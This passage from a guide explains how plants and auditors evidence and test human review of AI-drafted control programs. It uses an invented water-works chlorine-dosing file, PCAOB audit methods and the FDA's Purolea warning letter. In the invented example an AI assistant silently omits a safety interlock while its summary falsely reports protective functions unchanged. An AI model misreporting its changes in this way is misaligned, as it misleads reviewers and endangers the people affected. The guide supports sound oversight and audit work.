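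An auditor must be able to check the top claim. Zhao requires four things to be stated before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Qualified engineers review all AI output" includes none of them. A better claim is that every AI-drafted program released at the north works in September 2026 had prior approval under issue 6 of the change procedure. The plant would add that the evidence is the review system and the controller logs, and that a single unapproved release disproves the claim.

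Each change then needs a sub-claim for each of the five parts: competence, training, authority, the check before release and the record. The evidence goes under each sub-claim, with any doubts beside it. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) is about characterising and managing them. In a plant, each doubt needs an owner and a response, or an entry marking it as unresolved.

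An engineer could check her evidence file in an hour against the objections in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that one of its AI systems was unable to scheme. The outside reviewers objected that its case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight involved. They added that AI output may exceed what people can review, and that time pressure, alert fatigue and automation bias make human review less effective.

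Published argument patterns, which are reusable structures with gaps to fill in, mostly address related problems. Ward and Habli's pattern, in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, covers whether people can understand a model well enough for its use. It would help where an operator acts on a model's recommendations.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a case study closer to code review, in which an AI model replaces one of two people who evaluate tenders and assists the other. The argument must show that one person with the AI does no worse than two people did. A plant that replaces its second code reviewer with an AI checker needs to make the same argument to its auditor.

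These arguments also go out of date. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that wrong assumptions about how people interact with AI often lead to breakdowns, and propose reassessing those assumptions during operation. If the case assumes that reviewers have 30 minutes for each change, somebody should check every few months whether they still do.

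### Describing the reviewer's role

Some of the evidence is the same for every change, so the plant can write it once and refer to it from each record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template that suits this part of the file. It defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

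The template separates the task from its oversight. The oversight part covers the overseers' competencies, authority, responsibilities and intentions. It also covers how they monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene, and requires a record of the reasons for decisions. "Responsibilities" is a helpful addition to the five-part claim, because a reviewer may be able and entitled to check the simulation results but think that doing so is somebody else's job.

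Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. The code reviewer at the water works would belong to the real-time layer, where people stop or correct single outputs. An engineer who tracks the assistant's errors over months and asks for changes to the tool would belong to the systemic layer. Whoever enforces regulations and contracts would belong to the compliance layer. One person may fill several roles, provided the file states which.

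Trials of the template covered hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not a process plant. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. That is encouraging, though the trials tested whether the template was feasible and useful, not whether anyone caught more errors afterwards. The template describes a standing arrangement and needs individual review records to support it.

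### An invented file from a water works

In an invented example, the dosing pump at a water works cannot deliver less than 120 grams of chlorine an hour. That gives the normal dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre when the flow is 100 cubic metres an hour. At 40 cubic metres an hour, it would give 120 ÷ 40 = 3 milligrams per litre, so an interlock stops the pump when the flow stays below 100 cubic metres an hour for five seconds.

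An engineer, R. Doyle, asks an AI assistant to smooth the dosing when the flow fluctuates. The assistant rewrites the whole block and omits the interlock. J. Pettifer reviews the draft, rejects it, and approves a corrected version after simulation.

| Field | First review: version 2 | Second review: version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change number | 2026-118 | 2026-118 |
| AI system | Assistant 5.2, whole-block mode | Same draft; Doyle restored the interlock by hand |
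| Instructions and inputs | Saved prompt and running program (version 1); nobody attached the interlock list | Refusal from the first review; interlock list |
| Output | Version 2, hash 7c1e… | Version 3, hash b94a… |
| What the reviewer saw | Comparison with version 1; interlock list; AI summary: "protective functions unchanged" | Comparisons with versions 1 and 2; interlock list |
| Checks and results | Simulated fall in flow to 40: pump should stop after 5 seconds, but kept running at 3 mg/l | Same fall: pump stopped after 5 seconds. Failed flow sensor: pump stopped |
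| Decision and reason | Refused: "No stop below 100 m³/h. Item 7 on the interlock list is missing." | Approved: "Item 7 restored. Both simulated cases pass." |
| Identity and authority | Pettifer, personal account, password and token; copy of authorisation for dosing programs, valid to 30 June 2027 | Same, checked again at signing |
| Times | 15 September 2026, 09:40 to 10:52 | 16 September 2026, 13:15 to 14:20 |
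| Limits of the decision | Applies to version 2 only | Flows up to 600 m³/h; lapses if the pump or flow sensor changes; objections to the engineering manager |
| Release | No download in the controller log | Test download on 18 September with the chlorine line isolated; release on 21 September, 08:12; hash read back: b94a… |

The top claim is that version 3 entered live operation on 21 September only after a competent, trained and authorised person had checked it under issue 6 of the change procedure.

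| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt and response |
|---|---|---|
| Pettifer was competent | Observed test on unfamiliar dosing programs: 9 of 10 seeded faults found | She missed a timing fault, and the interlock has a timer. A second engineer timed the stop during the site test |
| She had training for this task | Training and practical test in whole-block mode, July 2026 | She trained on version 5.1. The supplier's notice for 5.2 lists only menu changes |
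| She had authority | Appointment letter; access list of 14 September; failed test download of an unapproved program | Nobody has tested the vendor's remote connection since May. Unresolved |
| She checked this version before release | Both review records; controller log; matching hashes | The controller's clock runs four minutes slow, which doesn't matter over a gap of five days |
| The review left a record | Signed records in a hash chain | The last hash went to the insurer on 1 September, so an administrator could still rewrite later entries. The next goes on 1 October |

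The saved inputs are more informative than the decision because they show that nobody gave the assistant the interlock list. The works can now attach that list to every future request for dosing code. The saved summary is useful for training because it describes the protective functions as unchanged, although the draft had lost one.

### Where files go wrong

Pasted reasons are hard for software to detect. Brandes damaged three synthetic records in 164 ways. A basic check of structure rejected every version with a required section deleted, but none with an empty answer or contradictory entries. Stricter checks can find empty fields but not stock phrases. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding,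 so the count is approximate.

A reviewer can test her reason by asking whether it would be equally true of any other change, as "Reviewed in line with procedure, no issues found" would be. A reason such as "Item 7 restored" is specific to the change she reviewed.

Records written after a decision are suspect even when they are accurate, because a reader can't tell an honest recollection from a justification. Brandes suggests flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but notes that the timestamp could also be false. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. If a record is late, the reviewer should date it to the day of writing, explain the delay and separate what she remembers from what the logs show.

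A missing model version often means the supplier hosts the tool and calls every version "latest". The auditor then can't tell whether the reviewer's training covered the version used, and if the supplier later announces a fault, the plant can't tell which programs to recheck. If the supplier won't provide a version number, the plant should at least save the date, the settings and the supplier's current release notes.

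The most damaging defect is an approval that nobody can tie to the running program. It happens when the reviewer signs a change number or a printout of the code instead of a hash. The plant can still read the program back from the controller and compare it with the approved source. The file should record the date of that comparison, because a match is evidence only of what the controller held that day, and another program may have run between the approval and the comparison. The draft Annex 11 recommends configuration auditing, which compares the actual system with its approved configuration to find unapproved changes. Running that comparison monthly would keep these defects from accumulating.

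### How much to record

An index lists where each record is, and a checklist confirms that each one exists, but neither shows why the records are sufficient. The water works could tick all ten fields even if the approved hash and the running hash in the file differed.

One weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them want them accepted. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), drawing on earlier work, notes that reviewers may settle for superficial review rounds that focus on how a case is presented. Reviewers may therefore be too lenient with a long, well-presented argument.

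An index and a short review record are enough for a change that can only waste a little product, such as the spacing of bottles on a conveyor. A checklist suits routine changes if the plant has already written the full argument for that type of change. Writing the full argument is worth the effort when the tool is new, when a fault could injure someone, or when an outside party will rely on the file without visiting the plant. The draft Annex 11 scales the detail of a system's requirements to the system's risk, complexity and novelty, which are sensible criteria for the evidence file too.

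If the refinery with 600 AI-drafted changes a year spent 45 minutes on each file, it would need 450 hours, more than five times the 80 hours it sets aside for the reviews. Software can fill in most fields, which leaves the reviewer to enter the checks and the reason. Suppose that takes one minute for each of 500 minor changes and ten minutes for each of 90 larger ones, and that ten hazardous changes get a full argument at two hours each. The total is 500 + 900 + 1,200 = 2,600 minutes, or about 43 hours. Unless the refinery adds those hours to the 80, reviewers will take them from the time they spend reading code.

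The plant should sort changes by the worst thing the altered program could do, never by the number of lines, since the low-flow interlock took up only three lines.

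## How auditors test and grade the evidence

It is better for an auditor to start with the plant than with the evidence files, because the files cover only the changes that somebody made a file for. The auditor first lists the programs in the plant's controllers and the changes that reached them during the audit period, then compares that list with the files and other sources.

| Step | What the auditor does | A common mistake |
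|---|---|---|
| Fix criteria and period | Writes down the clause, its issue number and the dates | Choosing the criterion after reading the file |
| Get the full list of changes | Collects download logs from every controller in scope | Accepting a list of approved changes |
| Test the design | Follows one change from request to running program | Assuming that people work as the procedure describes |
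| Sample | Picks the files, some by hazard and some at random | Letting the plant pick them |
| Trace | Matches approvals with programs in both directions | Starting only from approvals |
| Interview | Questions the reviewer and the manager separately | Asking questions that "yes" can answer |
| Repeat a review | Gives an old draft to a second engineer | Treating the signature as the review |
| Grade | Judges what the failure could have let through | Judging by what happened this time |
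| Report | States criterion, evidence, finding and grade | Leaving out what nobody tested |

### Criteria, period and a complete list

If issue 6 of the water works' change procedure took effect on 1 July 2026, a program released in June has to meet issue 5. An auditor who writes down which issue applies before opening any file won't be tempted to choose a requirement just because the evidence meets it.

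To list the changes, the auditor needs the controllers' own download logs, because the plant's change database holds only the changes that people registered. Some small PLCs store only the date of the latest download. For these, the next best sources are the log on the engineering workstation and the regular backups, which at least show that a program differed from one month to the next.

Financial auditors have probably published the most developed method for testing a human review, since a 2002 US law requires listed companies to assess their internal controls every year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing those companies. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) describes auditors who relied on computer-generated reports without testing the query behind them. A plant can have the same problem if a search for "AI-drafted changes"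 returns only those where an engineer ticked a box. The auditor should therefore ask for every download, pick a few without the tick and find out who or what drafted them.

To test the design, the auditor follows a single change from request to running program, using the same screens and documents as the staff. Financial auditors call this a walkthrough. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control, has the auditor ask staff at each important step what the procedure requires of them, including in cases other than the one being followed. At the water works, an auditor following a routine change might ask how it would have been handled at two in the morning. If staff answer that the shift manager has a password for making changes at that hour, the auditor has found an undocumented way to bypass the reviewer.

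The plant also has to give the auditor enough access to information. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the information auditors may need into four kinds: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (control designs, internal reports), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code). They write about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the same four kinds apply to a factory. An auditor with only structural and procedural information can judge how a review is designed but can tell almost nothing about how it operates. When a company restricts a financial auditor's work, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or give no opinion. A plant's auditor should at least name the controllers whose logs they did not see.

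### Tracing in both directions

To trace forwards, the auditor takes an approval, finds the download that followed and compares the hashes. This catches programs that changed after approval, such as the one with the shortened timer, but not programs that nobody reviewed, because those have no approval to start from.

To trace backwards, the auditor reads the running program out of the controller, calculates its hash and looks for an approval of that hash. The auditor then checks whether the approver was competent and authorised when they approved it. A program that arrived through a vendor's remote connection or from an old laptop has no matching approval, which is an audit finding.

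Suppose a plant has 40 approvals on file and its controllers logged 43 downloads. Tracing forward from approvals to downloads matches 40 out of 40. Tracing backward from downloads to approvals matches only 40 out of 43 and reveals three programs without an approval. These are the programs the auditor needs to find, and checking the 40 files more carefully would not have revealed them. PCAOB lists existence and completeness as separate claims in a company's accounts for a similar reason, since checking every invoice in the books will not reveal one that the bookkeeper left out.

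The auditor also needs the download log, because reading back the program in October won't show that an unreviewed program ran for a weekend in August.

Where an AI system acts on equipment directly, backward tracing starts from a command. The auditor picks a dose change from the log, checks that it was within the operating limits, and looks for the earlier approval that set those limits.

### What a signature proves

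The PCAOB tells auditors to determine whether a control is operating as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. A plant's auditor has to determine almost the same things. Its standard also ranks the available tests by how much evidence they usually produce. From least to most, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

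The 2013 alert applies this to reviews by managers. According to the PCAOB, confirming that somebody signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. The alert creates no new rules, but PCAOB staff had reason to remind auditors of the existing ones. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the 2010 inspections, the auditor had given an opinion on internal control without enough evidence to support it.

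The alert's worked example is a company with four branches. Each month an accountant at each branch compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year, then investigates any difference above a set threshold. The auditor takes the figures for selected months, repeats the comparison and checks whether the same differences stand out. The auditor also considers whether the threshold is low enough to catch an error that would matter.

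In a plant, a second engineer can repeat the review of an old draft with the same requirement and tools, but without seeing the first decision. If she finds a missing interlock in a program that the first reviewer approved, nothing else in the file can make up for it. If she approves it too, her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most drafts are sound and two careless reviewers would also agree. The test is better if it includes some drafts that somebody refused and compares the two engineers' reasons as well as their decisions. The plant's equivalent of the accountant's threshold is the setting that controls which changes the reviewer sees in the software that compares old and new code. If it hides altered constants to reduce clutter, even a diligent reviewer won't see a shortened timer.

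The PCAOB also warns auditors not to infer that a control works because they found no errors in the accounts. Similarly, a year without an incident is poor evidence that a plant's reviewers catch faults.

The comparison with accounts has limits. Small errors in a company's books can be tolerable because they are small next to the total, but 599 sound programs do not make up for one that lacks its interlock. Financial auditors also judge controls as of a single date. A company that replaces a weak control early enough may get a clean opinion without anyone testing the old one, whereas in a plant the programs approved under the old control are still running. A company can correct its published accounts, but correcting a program does not undo a chlorine release. The standard binds only the auditors of certain companies, so a plant's auditor can borrow its method but cannot cite the standard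 as a criterion.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call reviews that consist only of signatures "fictional human oversight", which they define as an arrangement that looks like human supervision although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. They want organisations to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need. Their article is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not show how common the problem is.

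They propose measures that include average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. The auditor can easily check the last of these by comparing each version a reviewer rejected with the version that eventually ran.

### How many files to read

Software can match hashes and dates across both lists for all 600 AI-drafted changes the refinery makes in a year, so the auditor doesn't need to sample for that check. Reading the reasons, opening the saved screens and repeating reviews take much longer, so the auditor has to choose which changes to examine that way.

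Suppose the auditor reads 25 files picked at random and finds no exceptions. If 11 per cent of all the files were defective, each pick would have an 89 per cent chance of being a good one, and 25 picks would have a 0.89²⁵ chance, or about 5 per cent, of all being good. The clean sample therefore supports only the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 11 per cent are defective. That could still be 66 files. (The reasoning is the same as for a reviewer who finds every seeded fault.)

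The auditor would have to read 56 files without finding an exception to bring the limit below 5 per cent. A single exception among the original 25 would raise the limit to about 17 per cent.

A random sample is also likely to miss the changes that matter most. Ten of the refinery's 600 changes are hazardous, and a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 65 per cent of the time. The auditor should read all ten, along with every emergency bypass and every refusal, and then sample at random from the rest. The auditor should keep the two sets of results separate, because two defects among the ten hazardous files would be serious but would not show how common defects are among the 500 minor ones.

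The PCAOB asks for more evidence as the risk attached to a control rises. Signs of higher risk include past errors, a change in the volume of transactions, new people in key roles and a control that depends on complex judgement. A plant that doubled its AI drafts in spring and replaced its senior reviewer in June has two of these signs. The standard also has auditors vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. A plant that knows the auditor always reads the March files could take more care with those than with the rest.

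An auditor who read files up to June and reports in October also needs some evidence about the months between. Asking whether anything has changed is enough only where the risk is low. Gomez and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that findings about an AI model go out of date fastest and findings about who may decide what go out of date slowest. Their ranking fits a plant whose supplier replaces the model in July while the list of approvers stays the same.

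Showing that a control failed takes less evidence than showing that it worked. One unapproved download is enough to disprove a claim in the file that every program had prior approval. The auditor may still read another 24 files to find out how far the problem extends, because that affects the grade.

### Questions that separate real from nominal authority

If an auditor asks reviewers whether they can refuse a change, nearly all will say yes, including those who have never dared to. Questions about particular events are harder to answer by repeating the procedure.

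| Question | Points to real authority | Points to nominal authority |
|---|---|---|
| "Which change did you last stop, and what ran instead?" | She names it, and the log shows a corrected version | It has never come up, or the same version ran a day later |
| "What did you check in the last one you approved?" | A particular condition, and why it was safe | "It looked fine" |
| "Show me how you would block this draft." | She does it on the test system within a minute | She looks for the button or calls a colleague |
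| "When did you last ask for more time?" | A date, and the release moved | "We don't really do that here" |
| "What can the AI change that you can't see?" | A specific limitation of the comparison screen | "Nothing, it's all in the summary" |
| To the production manager: "What did her last refusal cost?" | A figure, and no surprise at the question | "We found a way round it" |

The auditor has to follow up the answers. If a reviewer says she stopped a change in March, the auditor can check that against the controller's log in ten minutes. It also helps to ask two or three people about the same change, because a reviewer may make the story sound better to protect her employer or herself. The night shift is worth interviewing too, because senior engineers and auditors tend to work during the day and seldom meet the people who release changes at three in the morning.

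A reviewer who has no refusals to describe is not necessarily weak, and the second and third questions are fairer to her than the first.

### Major and minor nonconformity

Certification bodies usually grade a nonconformity as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for these bodies, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can count as a major one if together they show a systemic failure. The body must verify the correction of a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one.

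Financial auditing has a useful rule for grading weaknesses. According to the PCAOB, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will miss an error and on how large the error could be, not on whether an error has occurred. By this rule, an unapproved download is just as serious if the program turns out to work.

The auditor may take another control into account only if it is precise enough to catch the same fault. For example, a simulation that includes a failed flow sensor is a safeguard against a program that ignores such a failure, but a manager's monthly tour of the site is too imprecise to count.

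| Finding | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One approval gives "OK" as its reason; the others are specific | Minor | An isolated lapse, and a repeat review found no fault |
| A course certificate is missing for a reviewer who passed an observed test | Minor | Better evidence of her competence exists |
| The production manager can download over an objection | Major | No refusal is secure, even if he has never done it |
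| Three of 43 programs have no approval, all through the vendor's connection | Major | A whole route avoids the review |
| Nine of forty changes used the emergency route | Major, unless the plant can show the emergencies | People may be using the route to avoid the reviewer |

These grades are opinions about typical cases. A missing certificate becomes a major finding if the reviewer also failed the timing part of her test and kept approving timing changes. Regulators often use other scales or none, so an inspector may not agree with the plant's certification body about what counts as "minor".

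### What auditors themselves need

Under ISO 19011, the ISO guidelines for auditing, auditors should be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable and should base their conclusions on verifiable evidence. They need general audit skills and knowledge of the sector and discipline, though a team can pool its knowledge and bring in a technical expert. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including competence in AI. It doesn't bind a plant's internal auditors or its customers' auditors.

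Neither standard guarantees that the auditor can read a PLC program. An auditor who cannot is still able to compare dates, hashes and access lists, where many failures show up, but needs an engineer to repeat a review. Finding a suitable engineer can be difficult because the PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of anyone who has little competence or little objectivity, even if they are strong in the other. That rules out both an engineer who swaps approvals with the reviewer every week and an impartial accountant from head office, but a controls engineer from another site would be suitable.

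Internal auditors need protection for the same reason reviewers do. If the production manager sets an internal auditor's pay, the auditor is in a poor position to report that the manager can override a refusal. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as reporting directly to the board.

### The Purolea letter

In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied the demand for human review to AI-written documents in a drug factory. Its inspectors had visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, for three days in October 2025. The firm told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), the agents had created the firm's drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make and check each product.

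Nobody had properly reviewed these documents. The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. The missing review was itself the violation, so the FDA did not point to a particular error in the AI's text.

The inspectors also found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, which is evidence that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The firm replied that it hadn't known this was a legal requirement because the AI agent had never told it. An employee could have checked every AI-written document against the AI's own list of requirements and still have missed this one, because the list omitted it. An auditor should therefore establish which requirements apply without help from the plant's AI. A useful interview question is "How do you know which rules apply here?"

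Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, the FDA requires an authorised human representative of the quality unit to review and clear any AI output or recommendation. The agency told the firm to engage a qualified consultant to audit its entire operation and judge whether the corrections worked before the firm tries to resolve its status. The firm had 15 working days to reply and had to explain what it would do about products still on sale. It had already responded to the inspectors' observations, but the FDA found the response inadequate because it lacked supporting documents.

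Lawyers disagree a little about how much is new in the FDA's warning letter to Purolea. Earlier FDA letters about AI dealt with whether an AI system was itself a medical device, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains, so the use of AI in drug manufacturing is a new target. But James Boiani, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, considers it a traditional case in which AI was heavily involved. The rest of the letter supports his view, since inspectors saw insects and filth in the building and the firm had released products without testing them for harmful microorganisms. Purolea would almost certainly have received a warning letter without any AI, so the case is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a clean, well-run factory with a few unreviewed documents.

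Such cases also seem to be rare. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) describes a search of FDA letters and inspection reports for the words "Artificial Intelligence" and a review of five documents. In each document, AI was one of eight or nine observations and appeared beside more serious, better-established ones. The paper, an abridged preprint from a company with its own regulatory search tool, identifies the Purolea letter as the first from the FDA's drug centre to name AI as a contributing factor in such a finding for a finished medicine. The search misses documents that mention only a product's name. It also misses firms that didn't tell inspectors they used AI, whereas Purolea's use is on record because the firm brought it up.

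It is unclear how much review would satisfy the FDA. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Michael Davis, the acting director of the drug centre, wants an "expert" to clear AI output, though the letter doesn't use that word. The article also suggests that a company could review less as it proves its tool more reliable, but the FDA has not said so, and until it does, the people who sign have little reason to reduce their review.

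The FDA does not prohibit AI in this work. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) advises companies to validate the tool for its purpose and keep the validation in their quality records. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) recommends an audit trail that shows reviewers finding and resolving gaps in what the AI wrote. The audit trail is better evidence that a person did the review, which is still needed because a validated tool can produce a bad specification.

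### Auditing the water works file

According to the invented water works file, version 3 of a chlorine dosing program went live on 21 September 2026 only after J. Pettifer, a competent, trained and authorised person, had checked it. Suppose an auditor arrives in the first week of October. The criterion is issue 6 of the change procedure, which requires the approver to hold a current appointment letter.

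The auditor starts at the controller and reads back the program. Its hash begins b94a, the same as version 3. The review system shows that Pettifer approved that hash on 16 September, and her competence authorisation is valid until 30 June 2027. The appointment letter, a separate document that gives her the power to refuse a change, expired on 7 September, nine days before she signed. The file lists the letter as evidence but omits its expiry date, and the review system checks only the authorisation.

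This is a nonconformity. The matching hash shows which program is running, but not whether the person who approved it was entitled to. Without the match, the works would have a second, worse finding. The top claim is false as written, and the works has to change it.

The grade should be minor. The lapse removed Pettifer's formal authority but left her technical and practical authority in place. Her letter expired on 7 September, but she could still find a missing interlock. She refused version 2 on 15 September, and the controller's log shows that nobody downloaded it. The engineering manager says he forgot to renew the letter, and the records support his account: he renewed the other three reviewers' letters in August, and the register still lists Pettifer. She approved four more programs after her letter expired, and those approvals have the same defect and the same cause. A second engineer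 repeats the review of version 3 and finds no fault.

A review system that ignores appointment letters might accept an approval from someone whose appointment the works had withdrawn for careless reviewing. Severity depends on what could happen, so this is a good argument for a major grade. The auditor asks what the works does when it withdraws an appointment. The administrator disables the person's account the same day, and a trial with a test account confirms that a disabled account can no longer approve anything. The gap is therefore limited to letters that expire unnoticed, and the grade is not major. It would be major if the test account had still worked.

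The auditor also has to consider whether this weakness combines with another. According to the file, nobody has tested the vendor's remote connection since May, and that also concerns authority. At the auditor's request, the works tries to load an unapproved program onto a spare controller through the connection, and the system blocks it. If the program had loaded, the works would have had a more serious problem than the lapsed letter.

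Another auditor could reasonably be stricter. An inspector on a British nuclear site probably would be, because the licence itself requires people who control safety-related operations to be appointed. At the water works, version 3 can keep running while a reviewer with a current letter checks it and the other four programs. The works should record these checks as late reviews and make the system check both expiry dates. The manager can sign a new letter for Pettifer that afternoon, as long as he dates it the same day.
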